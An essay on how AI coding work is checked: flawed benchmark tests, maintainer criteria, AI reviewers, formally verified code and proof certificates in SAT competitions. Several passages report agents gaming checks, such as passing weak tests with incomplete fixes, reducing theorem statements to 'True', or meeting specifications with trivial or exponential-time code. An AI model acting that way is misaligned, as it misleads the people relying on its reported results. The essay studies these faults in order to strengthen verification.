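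OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Some had overly strict tests, and others had descriptions that were misleading or left out requirements. Still others had tests that covered too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

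Even if only 200 tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 56 of them. It may have guessed the missing requirements, remembered them, or submitted incomplete work that passed weak tests, and the score does not show which.

Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, checked the tests for 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. According to VentureBeat, the tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones, while DeepSWE's tests made almost no errors. Datacurve had an interest in that result and relied on a model judge to decide which solutions were correct. Still, its figures and OpenAI's audit both suggest that SWE-Bench Pro rejects good code more often than it accepts bad code. Better tests would therefore raise some scores and lower others.

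### Writing down what maintainers want

Even if the tests were fixed, maintainers would still have to read a patch to judge whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions, and they have more and more to read. Shen and colleagues cite a study of 806 projects in which the amount of code added rose by 281% in the first month after the projects adopted an AI coding agent, though the increase faded after two months. In another dataset, teams that used AI heavily spent 91% more time reviewing each pull request.

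The most ambitious attempt to automate the maintainers' part is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how they divided "mergeable" into separate criteria:

| What the maintainer wants | How FrontierCode checks it | Is the check mechanical? |
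|---|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Hidden tests | Yes, unless a model first adapts the tests to the patch's names and wording |
| The project still builds and passes its style checks | A command that must finish without an error | Yes |
| The patch includes meaningful tests | The patch's own tests must fail on the old code | Yes |
| The patch changes only what it needs to | Limits on files and changed lines | Yes, though a model sometimes also judges the changes |
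| The code is readable and follows conventions | A model compares the patch with written criteria | No |

Some criteria are "blockers", and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted sum of the criteria it meets. To find loopholes, each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the official one, to make sure the criteria accept it.

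One task shows why tests of behaviour are not enough. The model has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning a program prints. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the error output, which the maintainer had made a blocker. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the output could catch this. But if a developer later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` writes, the first line of each multi-line warning will go to one place and the rest to another.

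When Cognition released the benchmark in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer wrong verdicts than on SWE-Bench Pro. Outsiders can't easily check that figure, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models don't train on them. Epoch AI rates the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

The rule about the patch's own tests uses a mechanical check to address the most common fault found in METR's first study. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write tests for existing code, similarly requires that the tests pass on the working code and fail when the relevant part is replaced with a stub that does nothing. Both rules catch tests that would pass whatever the code did. They do not show that a test is thorough, since even a trivial test of a new function fails when the function does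 not exist. *SWE Atlas* uses a model to judge thoroughness.

Another approach is to measure how existing code affects later work. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) gives agents a new task in a codebase that already contains either an agent's or a person's solution to an earlier task. Building on agents' code lowered the success rate more often than building on people's code, with differences of up to 13.1%. Tests can measure part of what maintainers mean by maintainable, but only after someone has tried to extend the code.

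For everything else, developers mostly use model judges. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) has a model write a list of criteria from the issue and the repository, then scores patches against it without running any code. Repeated scoring against the same list gives consistent results. On one benchmark, scoring only the patches that had failed the tests still ranked 15 systems in much the same order as the tests did. Beyond the scores' agreement with the tests, the study does not establish that they measure how well a patch meets its requirements.

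Shen and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that uses AI review to screen code, measured how well AI reviewers catch bad patches. They gave three Claude 5.5 models the 90 Django patches described above, all of which had passed the original tests. The reviewers could run the code and write tests. More effort helped. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no other combination of model and effort did better.

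Across all nine combinations, the reviewers accepted 290 of 495 wrong patches and rejected 27 of 315 correct ones. If one in six incoming patches (17%) were wrong, a reviewer with these error rates would lower that share to about 11% among the patches it accepted. The improvement is modest, but a review by Opus 5.5 cost only about nine cents. The reviewers may also be better than these figures indicate, because many of the "wrong" patches broke requirements that the issue did not clearly state.

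### Whether stronger models close the gap

METR's March study gives weak evidence that the gap between passing tests and being accepted by maintainers was widening. From mid-2024 to late 2025, the models' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. When only models that were the best available at release are included, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the trend is reversed.

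The faults in newer models' patches became less serious. Claude Opus 4 passed the maintainers' review hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches failed only on code quality, whereas the older model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. METR had suggested that training with tests as the reward might improve only what tests can measure, but these models do not clearly fit that pattern.

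Studies using automatic code analysers give mixed results on whether newer or stronger models write better code. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) compares patches from older and newer Claude and DeepSeek models on SWE-bench problems that both had solved. The newer models solved more problems overall, but their patches for these shared problems did not consistently run faster, use less memory or contain fewer of the faults that analysers detect. Including only problems that the older models could already solve may leave less room for improvement. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) compares 13 current models and finds that the stronger ones write cleaner and safer code, though not faster code. Even the best agents in that study left working but insecure code in about four in ten repository tasks.

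*Beyond Passing Tests* also casts some doubt on METR's hope that better prompting would fix the quality problems. Asking a model for higher quality did not reduce the number of faults the analysers found. Generating several attempts and choosing the best helped more. But analysers do not check everything maintainers care about, such as whether a patch reuses the project's existing functions.

The most recent evidence favours the strongest models. In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* introduced larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Many of these criteria test thoroughness, such as whether the agent also fixed the same bug in neighbouring code.

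| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Opus 5.5 lost about nine points under the stricter standards, and Kimi K3 lost more than 26. If stronger models were only better at passing tests, one would expect the extra design criteria to lower their scores at least as much as weaker models' scores. But the new tasks also involve much larger changes, so the weaker models may simply have failed to get the code working.

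Developers already accept much of the work that agents submit. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examines 33,596 pull requests that agents submitted on GitHub and finds that 71% were merged, with GitHub's Copilot having the lowest rate at 43%. This doesn't contradict METR's results, because developers choose which tasks to give an agent and can ask for corrections before they merge. The rejected pull requests tended to be larger and to fail more automatic checks, so those checks are still useful to maintainers. Newer models also seem to save developers time. METR found in early 2025 that AI tools slowed experienced developers down, but METR (2026) reports a speed-up with later models. The actual speed-up was probably larger than the one measured, because some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study.

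A merged patch is not necessarily a good one either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reran 30 merged patches that agents had said would make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement on the main workload, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 14 of the 30, generated tests revealed a change in behaviour that was missing from the description. Most of the 30 patches came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old, slow code. The maintainers would have needed a more mechanical check in the form of a speed measurement they could run themselves before merging.

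## Programs delivered with a proof of correctness

Unlike tests, a proof of correctness covers every input the specification allows. Until recently, these proofs took so much work that very little software had one. Language models now write many of them with far less work, so greater capability has made outputs in this area more checkable. But a proof checker compares a program only with its specification, and many specifications leave out something the user wanted.

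### How a verified program is built

The developer first writes a specification, then the code. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the specification consists of preconditions, which limit the inputs, and postconditions, which the output must satisfy. The verifier usually also needs annotations, which help it prove the program correct but do not affect how the program runs.

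The most important kind of annotation is the loop invariant, a condition that holds before and after every pass through a loop. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, give the example of a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. The postcondition is that the total s equals n(n + 1)/2. The loop counts upwards with a variable i, and its invariant is s = i(i + 1)/2. Dafny has to establish three things:

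1. The invariant holds at the start, when i and s are both 0.
2. Each pass preserves it. The program raises i by 1 and adds the new value to s, and i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2.
3. The loop stops when i = n, and the invariant then gives the postcondition.

Dafny also confirms that the loop stops, because i gets closer to n on every pass. Together these checks cover every n.

Dafny passes such conditions to an SMT solver, a program that looks for proofs of logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar objects. Verus does the same for programs written in Rust. In Lean, the developer or a model proves a theorem about the program, and the kernel checks the proof. Anyone can recheck a Lean proof from the file alone, but a pass in Verus is a solver result that nobody can recheck outside Verus, as Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed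 Rust Verifier*.

### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose a developer wants to sort a list of whole numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition, on the line that begins with `ensures`, requires that no element of the output b be larger than a later one. The body always returns an empty list, and Dafny accepts it without any annotations because an empty list has no two elements to be out of order.

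The developer can rule this out by also requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input:

```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records which elements a list contains and how often each occurs, but not their order. For the input [3, 1, 3], the two conditions work out like this:

| Output | In order? | A rearrangement of the input? |
|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Yes | No |
| [1, 3] | Yes | No |
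| [3, 1, 3] | No | Yes |
| [1, 3, 3] | Yes | Yes |

Dafny now rejects the empty list, so the developer needs a real sorting algorithm and the annotations to prove it correct. If the routine repeatedly swaps the smallest remaining element into the next position, its loop needs three main invariants: the finished part is in order, nothing in it is larger than anything in the rest, and the whole list is still a rearrangement of the input.

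For whole numbers, the two postconditions allow only one output. They would allow several if the program sorted emails by sender, because they do not fix the order of emails from the same person. They also do not limit running time, so a program could meet them by trying every rearrangement until it found one in order, which might take over two billion billion attempts for 20 different numbers.

Real verified programs have this fault. Breen and colleagues had models write Dafny solutions to programming competition problems, then ran the verified ones on the competition's tests. Of 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems, 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. Some of the slowness came from translating Dafny into Python. *P³* (2026) reports that on two other benchmarks, agents sometimes met the formal specification with exponential-time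 programs, so the researchers added plain-language instructions about the expected algorithm or speed.

### The vericoding benchmark

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) use "vericoding" to mean writing both code and proof from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications, about half of them new or newly translated, and tested nine models on those that passed quality checks. The models had five attempts on most tasks and received the verifier's error messages after each failure.

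| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | 2,166 | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | GPT-5, 17.9% | 27% |

The table leaves out about 4,000 Lean tasks with weaker specifications, which Bursuc and colleagues scored separately. They suggest that Verus was harder than Dafny partly because Rust's numbers have a fixed size, so each proof must also rule out overflow. Models had probably learned Lean mostly from mathematics. In all three languages, the models wrote code easily but had trouble with the proofs.

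### What frontier models changed

These results are now well out of date. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, dates the change to the frontier models of late 2025, in particular Claude Opus 4.5. Donaldson had worked for 12 years on formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and verify software, before switching to fuzzing, which tests programs on large numbers of random inputs. Fuzzing cannot prove a program correct, but it finds real bugs in very large programs, where formal methods seldom worked. The seL4 operating system kernel, for example, has 8,700 lines of C and needed about 165,000 lines of human-written proof.

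Donaldson attributes the change to invariants and proofs being hard for people to find but easy for a program to check. A model can therefore propose one after another, and its mistakes waste computing time, but a sound checker rejects them. Donaldson had never used Lean before completing a sizeable proof in it with a model's help. Donaldson is less optimistic about fully automatic verification, because a better language model cannot reduce the number of states a program can be in.

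The benchmark VeriContest, published in May 2026, shows that writing specifications and proofs was still difficult. It has about 1,000 competition problems in Rust. In one attempt at each, GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 92% of the problems and an adequate specification for 48%. When given both the code and the specification, it wrote an acceptable Verus proof for 14%.

By October, the proofs had become cheap. Serbanuta and colleagues translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, later used its lowest effort setting to prove the 50 theorems that had taken Opus longest.

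The two results are not directly comparable, because Opus 5.5 could submit each proof up to 40 times and run Lean in between. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore gave it the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten, so much of the improvement came from letting it see and correct its errors. The Verus proofs had been public since May and might have been in its training data, but nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems. The study used the benchmark's existing specifications, so it is not evidence that writing specifications has become equally easy.

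In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) settled all 189 tasks in another benchmark, VERINA, by proving each statement or its negation. The existing benchmarks had become too easy, so the team had models generate harder statements about Rust programs. Their system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 when given 30 minutes for each. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since a model wrote them. *AutoSpec* (2026), another new benchmark, is also far from solved, especially its tasks on graphs and matrices.

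Whole repositories are harder than single functions because the proofs depend on one another. In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), agents had 90 minutes to write the code and proofs for each of 43 repositories. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at high effort, met 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 repositories. In the successful runs, agents built libraries of intermediate results that many proofs could share. In five cases, an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications.

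### A compiler and an operating system

AI agents have also helped to verify much larger programs. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) describes a verified compiler that agents built in 34 days under one human supervisor. CompCert, a different compiler, has a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces preserves the behaviour of the C program. Its first version took two or three person-years, depending on the account.

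In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved CompCert itself to Lean from Rocq, a similar proof assistant. One expert directed the agents for about six weeks, but only three of 1,071 human messages gave technical direction. The agents then had 24 hours to improve each version of the compiler without breaking its correctness theorem. Programs compiled with the improved Lean version ran 11.7% faster than with the original CompCert, compared with 2.3% faster for the improved Rocq version. Each version had only one trial, so the difference may be partly luck.

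In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system kernel, in 102 days. They found 11 bugs in the kernel, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The proof is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq and covers the compiled code down to individual processor steps, as well as several user programs.

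Nobody has to read most of those 1.6 million lines. Agents wrote many intermediate specifications for parts of the kernel, but if these do not fit together, Rocq rejects the proof of the final theorem. A reader therefore needs to examine only that theorem and the model of the hardware. The theorem implies, for example, that if a user types `echo hello world`, the console can print only "hello world" or one of certain error messages.

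A system that never printed anything would also satisfy this theorem, much as the empty list satisfied the first sorting specification. Running xv6 once shows that it does print. The theorem also does not cover whether one process can leak data to another, which would matter a great deal in a system with several users.

### Weak and wrong specifications

Weak specifications are common. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) lists 23 faulty entries in two benchmarks of verified code. AI provers exposed the faults while trying to prove the entries. The most common fault was wrong logic in the specification, followed by bugs in the supplied programs and missing preconditions.

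A verifier can even accept a program that has no postcondition. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system that generates programs by way of Dafny, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of its output on HumanEval. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked little more than whether they were well-formed and would terminate. The examples in the system's prompt had none either, so the missing postconditions are more a reason to doubt the 99.1% figure than to doubt the model's ability. The researchers' own system requires every program to have a postcondition that refers to the specification, but 11 to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

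When the agents in the CompCert project first translated its theorems, they reduced 1,091 statements to "True", which anything satisfies, and the code still compiled. Other agents compared the translation with the original and found the problem before the main work on the proofs began. Developers of new software cannot make this check because they have no original.

Donaldson argues that as proofs become easier to produce, reviewing and testing specifications becomes more important, because a proof checker cannot catch mistakes in a specification. Developers can test a specification much as they test a program, by checking that it accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. *SpecRL* (2026) has a language model generate plausible wrong outputs, such as results that are off by one. A test with the input [3, 1, 3] and an empty output would have exposed the weakness in the sorting specification.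 *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) describes a similar case, a routine that picks the odd numbers out of a list. Its specification did not require them to stay in their original order, and tests caught the omission.

Another method is to make small changes to a correct program and count how many of the altered versions the verifier rejects. *Spec-Harness* (2026) applies this method to a routine that swaps upper and lower case. The verifier rejected 94% of the altered programs with an exact specification, 36% with a weak one written by a model, and 9% with an empty one. The score can rank specifications, but it does not show a developer what to fix.

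Tests of a specification cover only some cases, but work by Donaldson and colleagues suggests that a modest number may reveal many of the faults. They checked the specifications of two languages for graphics processors with a tool that examined every case up to a certain size. All the problems they found appeared in small examples, and larger searches after the repairs found no more.

### What resists specification

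Most large programs have no concise statement of everything they should do. The software that runs language models is an exception, which is partly why Donaldson's new project, Keystone, aims to verify it. A model's next token is a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text, so the researchers can try to prove that a fast implementation computes that function.

Usability depends on how people react to a program. A developer can specify that every button has a label and that "undo" restores the previous state, but not that a new user will understand the label. A program could check some of the rules for fitting into a codebase, such as a ban on duplicating an existing function. But many of a project's conventions are only habits of its maintainers, who may therefore reject a patch that meets its specification.

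Maintainability depends on future changes that nobody has specified yet, and a proof makes those changes more work because it has to change with the code. When the seL4 team added one feature to their kernel, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that verifying a modified program is not necessarily easier than verifying the original. Donaldson thinks this objection would be much weaker if models can repair proofs automatically, and cites growing evidence that they can. In the xv6 project, though, changing existing specifications was still the slowest part of the work.

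Agents were also poor at choosing the concepts that keep a large proof manageable. Their first specifications for the xv6 file system described the contents of individual disk blocks, which made the specifications long and fragile. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to make the agents introduce files and directories as separate concepts before the proof could be finished. Rocq could check each proof step under either design, but it could not detect that the first design was bad.

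## SAT solvers: how a competition rule made answers checkable

Dafny and Verus pass their conditions to SMT solvers, most of which are built around a simpler program called a SAT solver. A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables can be true or false and decides whether some choice of values makes the formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to verify hardware and software, and mathematicians use them to search through enormous numbers of cases. For a long time, users could easily check a "yes" but had to take a "no" on trust. That changed when the rules of an annual competition required a proof for a "no" to count.

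### Why "no" is harder to check than "yes"

Most solvers read a formula as a list of clauses. A clause joins literals (variables or their negations) with "or", and a solution has to make every clause true. Consider these three clauses:

(x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y)

Setting both x and y to true satisfies every clause. The solver prints this assignment, and a short program can confirm it by going through the clauses once. The assignment is a certificate that requires no extra work from the solver.

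With a fourth clause, (not x or not y), the formula has no solution and is called unsatisfiable. Anyone can confirm this by trying all four combinations of values, but a formula with 300 variables has more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

*Rules of the 2011 SAT Competition* (Järvisalo, Le Berre and Roussel, 2011) disqualified solvers for wrong answers, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" counted as wrong only if the formula was already known to be satisfiable. If nobody had found a solution, a wrong "unsatisfiable" looked the same as a correct one. This was a practical problem because "unsatisfiable" often means that a chip or program has no fault of a certain kind. In 2010, Robert Brummayer, Florian Lonsing and Armin Biere had reported that tests on random formulas could expose crashes and wrong answers in solvers.

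### A proof in two lines

A typical solver tries values, runs into a contradiction, and learns a new clause that keeps it from repeating the mistake. A clausal proof lists the learned clauses in order and ends with the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. The SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2013) explains how a checker tests each clause by reverse unit propagation (RUP). The checker assumes that every literal in the new clause is false, then fills in the values that the existing clauses force. If this produces a contradiction, the new clause follows from the existing ones, and the checker adds it to the formula.

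For the four clauses above, the proof consists of the clause "x" and the empty clause:

1. The checker assumes that x is false. The clause (x or y) then forces y to be true, which violates (x or not y). So x must be true.
2. The empty clause contains nothing to assume. Since x is true, (not x or y) forces y to be true, which violates (not x or not y). The formula therefore has no solution.

If x is variable 1 and y is variable 2, with a 0 at the end of each clause, the whole proof file reads:

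```
1 0
0
```

The checker never has to guess, so it can be much simpler than the solver. In Alkassar and colleagues' scheme, the list of clauses is the certificate w. A certifying algorithm is one that supplies a certificate with each answer.

The standard format, DRAT, extends RUP by letting a proof delete clauses the checker no longer needs, which speeds up checking. It also lets a proof add some clauses that do not follow from the formula but cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. For example, a solver may introduce a new variable z as shorthand for "x and y". The clause (not z or x) does not follow from a formula that never mentions z, but any solution to that formula still works once z has the right value.

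The solver may add such a clause C exactly when C contains a literal ℓ that passes the following test. For every existing clause D that contains the negation of ℓ, the checker sets all the literals of C and all the other literals of D to false, and propagation must then produce a contradiction. When the solver adds (not z or x), no existing clause contains z, so the literal (not z) passes immediately.

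Checkers can have bugs too, so the SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026) specifies two stages. An ordinary program first processes the proof, and then a formally verified checker makes the final decision. Lean divides the work between tactics and kernel in much the same way.

### From an experiment to a requirement

In 2011 the SAT Competition had a separate track for proofs, with no prizes or official ranking. In 2013 its *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* required proofs from sequential solvers in the tracks for unsatisfiable formulas.

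At first the organisers accepted several formats. The resolution format records each new clause and the earlier clauses that produce it. These proofs are quick to check, but they can be huge, and modifying a solver to write them is hard. RUP proofs take longer to check, but developers typically needed only about ten lines of code to produce them. According to the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014), every entrant in 2013 chose a format based on RUP. The organisers then settled on DRAT, which also accepts RUP proofs.

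The requirement reached the Main track in 2016 (Balyo, Heule and Järvisalo, 2017, *SAT Competition 2016*). The penalties later became stricter. *The Results of SAT Competition 2023* (Balyo, Heule and colleagues, 2023) announced that from 2024 a wrong proof would disqualify a solver even if its answer was correct.

| Competition | Which solvers had to prove a "no" | What happened if the checker rejected a proof |
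|---|---|---|
| 2011 | None | No effect on the ranking |
| 2013 and 2014 | Sequential solvers in the tracks for unsatisfiable formulas | The formula did not count as solved |
| 2016 | All solvers in the Main track | The formula did not count as solved |
| 2023 | All solvers in the Main track | The formula did not count as solved |
| Since 2024 | All solvers in the Main track | Disqualification |

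The current SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* still applies this rule only to the Main track, which is for sequential solvers. Parallel solvers have to print an assignment when they answer "yes" but don't have to provide a proof when they answer "no".

*The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the checkers found no wrong proofs in the first year of the stricter penalty. This is strong evidence that the solvers' answers on those formulas were right, though it does not show that the solvers were free of bugs.

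### Two hundred terabytes

The size of a proof can be a serious problem. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to settle the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. It asks whether people can colour all the positive whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² have the same colour. Each number gets a variable, true for red and false for blue, and each triple gives two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 they are

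(v₃ or v₄ or v₅), (not v₃ or not v₄ or not v₅)

The numbers up to 7,824 have such a colouring, but those up to 7,825 do not. The colouring for 7,824 serves as its own certificate and needs one bit per number, so it fits in less than a kilobyte. Showing that no colouring exists for 7,825 took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a DRAT proof of almost 200 terabytes. The researchers checked the proof and published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone with enough computing power can reconstruct it.

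Competition proofs are smaller, but a few runs in 2014 already exceeded the local storage limit of 100 gigabytes, according to the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020). *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest are now approaching a terabyte. It also states that certificates can grow exponentially in the worst case, unless NP and coNP, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same.

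### What DRAT made difficult

Some of the most effective ways to show that a formula has no solution, such as parity reasoning, do not work clause by clause. In the worked example, (x or y) and (not x or not y) mean that exactly one variable is true, so x + y is odd. The other two clauses mean that x and y are equal, so x + y is even. A solver that extracts these two equations can detect the contradiction at once. But a parity equation with k variables takes 2ᵏ⁻¹ clauses to write out directly, so a single addition of long equations can require a very long clausal proof.

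Counting arguments cause similar trouble. Five pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only four holes. A solver can prove this by adding inequalities. Each pigeon occupies at least one hole, so the total number of occupied places is at least five. Each hole holds at most one pigeon, so the total is at most four. In ordinary resolution, proofs grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. DRAT allows shorter proofs that use extra variables, but solvers have difficulty finding them.

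Symmetry breaking was the hardest technique to fit into the format. The holes are interchangeable, so a solver can save time by exploring only one of several equivalent arrangements. It might add the clause "pigeon 1 is not in hole 1", which rules out some valid arrangements whenever any exist. To justify the clause, a proof must show how to repair an arrangement that violates it, here by swapping holes 1 and 2.

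DRAT can express this for a single symmetry, but once the solver has added clauses to break that symmetry, the formula is no longer symmetric in the same way, and a second swap may violate the new clauses. Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues write that nobody knows a general way to justify the remaining symmetries in DRAT, or whether one exists (*Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables*, 2025).

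Developers therefore had to omit or disable such techniques when a solver needed to write a proof. In the 2016 competition, for example, BreakIDCOMiniSatPS, a solver with symmetry breaking, could not write proofs, so it entered only the No-Limits track, which did not require them. It won by solving 178 of 350 formulas, against 162 for the runner-up. Balyo, Heule and Järvisalo called this a very decisive win. In the Main track, by comparison, only two formulas separated the top three solvers.

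### VeriPB and the return of symmetry breaking

VeriPB is a proof format and checker that works with inequalities instead of clauses, so the pigeon argument takes only a few additions. It also handles any number of symmetries. The proof defines an order on all assignments and shows that each repair leads to an assignment strictly earlier in that order. A repair may violate a clause the solver added before, but there are only finitely many assignments, so repeated repairs must eventually reach one that satisfies everything.

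The first version of this method was slow because it compared assignments as binary numbers, with coefficients as large as 2ⁿ⁻¹ for n variables. For 1,000 variables, the largest coefficient has 301 digits. Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues replaced these numbers with extra variables. In their experiments, writing the proof then increased running time by only a constant factor, and checking became much faster.

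The competition admitted the proof checker VeriPB in 2023. Solvers had 5,000 seconds per formula and checkers had 45,000. If the checker ran out of time, the formula counted as unsolved. The organisers also calculated a ranking that counted those formulas as solved, and awarded a special prize to BreakID-Kissat, a solver that uses symmetry breaking. By 2024 checking the proof had become the slow step, and VeriPB ran out of time on 25 proofs, compared with 17 for the DPR checker and two for GRAT.

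Researchers also developed symmetry breaking that is easier to prove correct. Anders, Codel and Heule (2026), in *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT*, restricted their tool Satsuma to adding clauses with a single literal, each with a swap that justifies it. They tested it on 386 formulas from the 2025 competition with the solver CaDiCaL:

| Method | Average running time, including preprocessing |
|---|---|
| CaDiCaL alone | 1,883 seconds |
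| With the new method | 1,694 seconds |
| With conventional symmetry breaking | 1,594 seconds |

Checking the symmetry part of the proofs took about 16 seconds on average in an ordinary checker and another 1.5 seconds in a second checker. The new method's proofs are easier to check, but the conventional method was still about 6% faster at solving.

That advantage did not last long. *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026), a second paper by the same researchers that year, presented a method that substantially outperformed both while producing compact proofs. It breaks symmetries in several rounds and simplifies the formula between them. On the 2025 formulas, it improved CaDiCaL's average running time by 22%, counting each unsolved formula as twice the time limit.

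In July 2026 a combination of Satsuma and the solver Kissat won the Main track with 276 formulas solved, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) by SAtRes, a research group that also competed. Ten years earlier, a solver with symmetry breaking had been confined to the No-Limits track. The proof rule had only delayed the technique's use in the Main track.

### The cost of checking, and parallel solvers

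*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for sequential solvers, checking a proof now takes about as long as finding it. Checking is much faster when the proof is in LRAT, a format that lists the earlier clauses the checker needs at each step. Memory can still be a problem. The 2025 competition ran on machines with 30 gigabytes, down from 128, and several runs crashed, some while checking large proofs. Codel and colleagues asked whether a future track should rank solvers by their combined solving and checking time.

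Parallel solvers are harder to certify because they run many copies that exchange clauses, and a proof has to put all the clauses in a consistent order. They are also the strongest solvers. In 2026 the parallel solver Mallob solved 300 formulas in at most 1,000 seconds each on 32 cores, and 301 in at most 200 seconds each on 800 cores. The competition's rules allowed it to answer "no" without a proof.

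The SAtRes group, which develops Mallob, also entered a version that checks its reasoning while it runs. This version did significantly worse in 2026. Checking may not have been the main reason, because it also used CaDiCaL instead of Kissat for the search. In 2024, a checked version came third in the parallel track, solving 345 formulas to the winner's 353, and ranked above the group's unchecked entry. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) announces the first formally verified program for such real-time checking. The group has also developed a format that lets parallel solvers write and check their proofs in parallel.

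### Why the rule worked

The competition started with an exact specification. A formula either has a solution or does not, and all entrants read the same file. In most other fields, people would first have to agree on what a correct output is.

The DRAT format was also easy for developers to adopt. The related competition for SMT solvers has precise specifications and established organisers too, but none of the five tracks that SMT-COMP (2026) lists is for proofs. SMT formulas can involve arithmetic, arrays and other theories, each with its own rules of reasoning, so agreeing on one simple format is harder.

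Finally, the organisers controlled the ranking, and developers wanted a place in it. The organisers could have lost entrants by demanding too much at once, but they introduced proofs in an experimental track, waited years before disqualifying solvers for bad proofs, and for a time ran a track that did not require proofs. Organisers of other competitions have made different choices. The 2026 contest for solvers that work with inequalities has tracks both with and without certificates, according to rules published by CRIL, a French computer science laboratory.

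Hardware model checking tests whether a circuit design can ever reach a forbidden state. Its competition recently went further and made certificates compulsory for all results. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (2025) reports that checking them added very little work, and that the winner outperformed the best earlier model checker, which had not produced certificates. Requiring certificates evidently did not prevent that improvement, though it may not have contributed to it.

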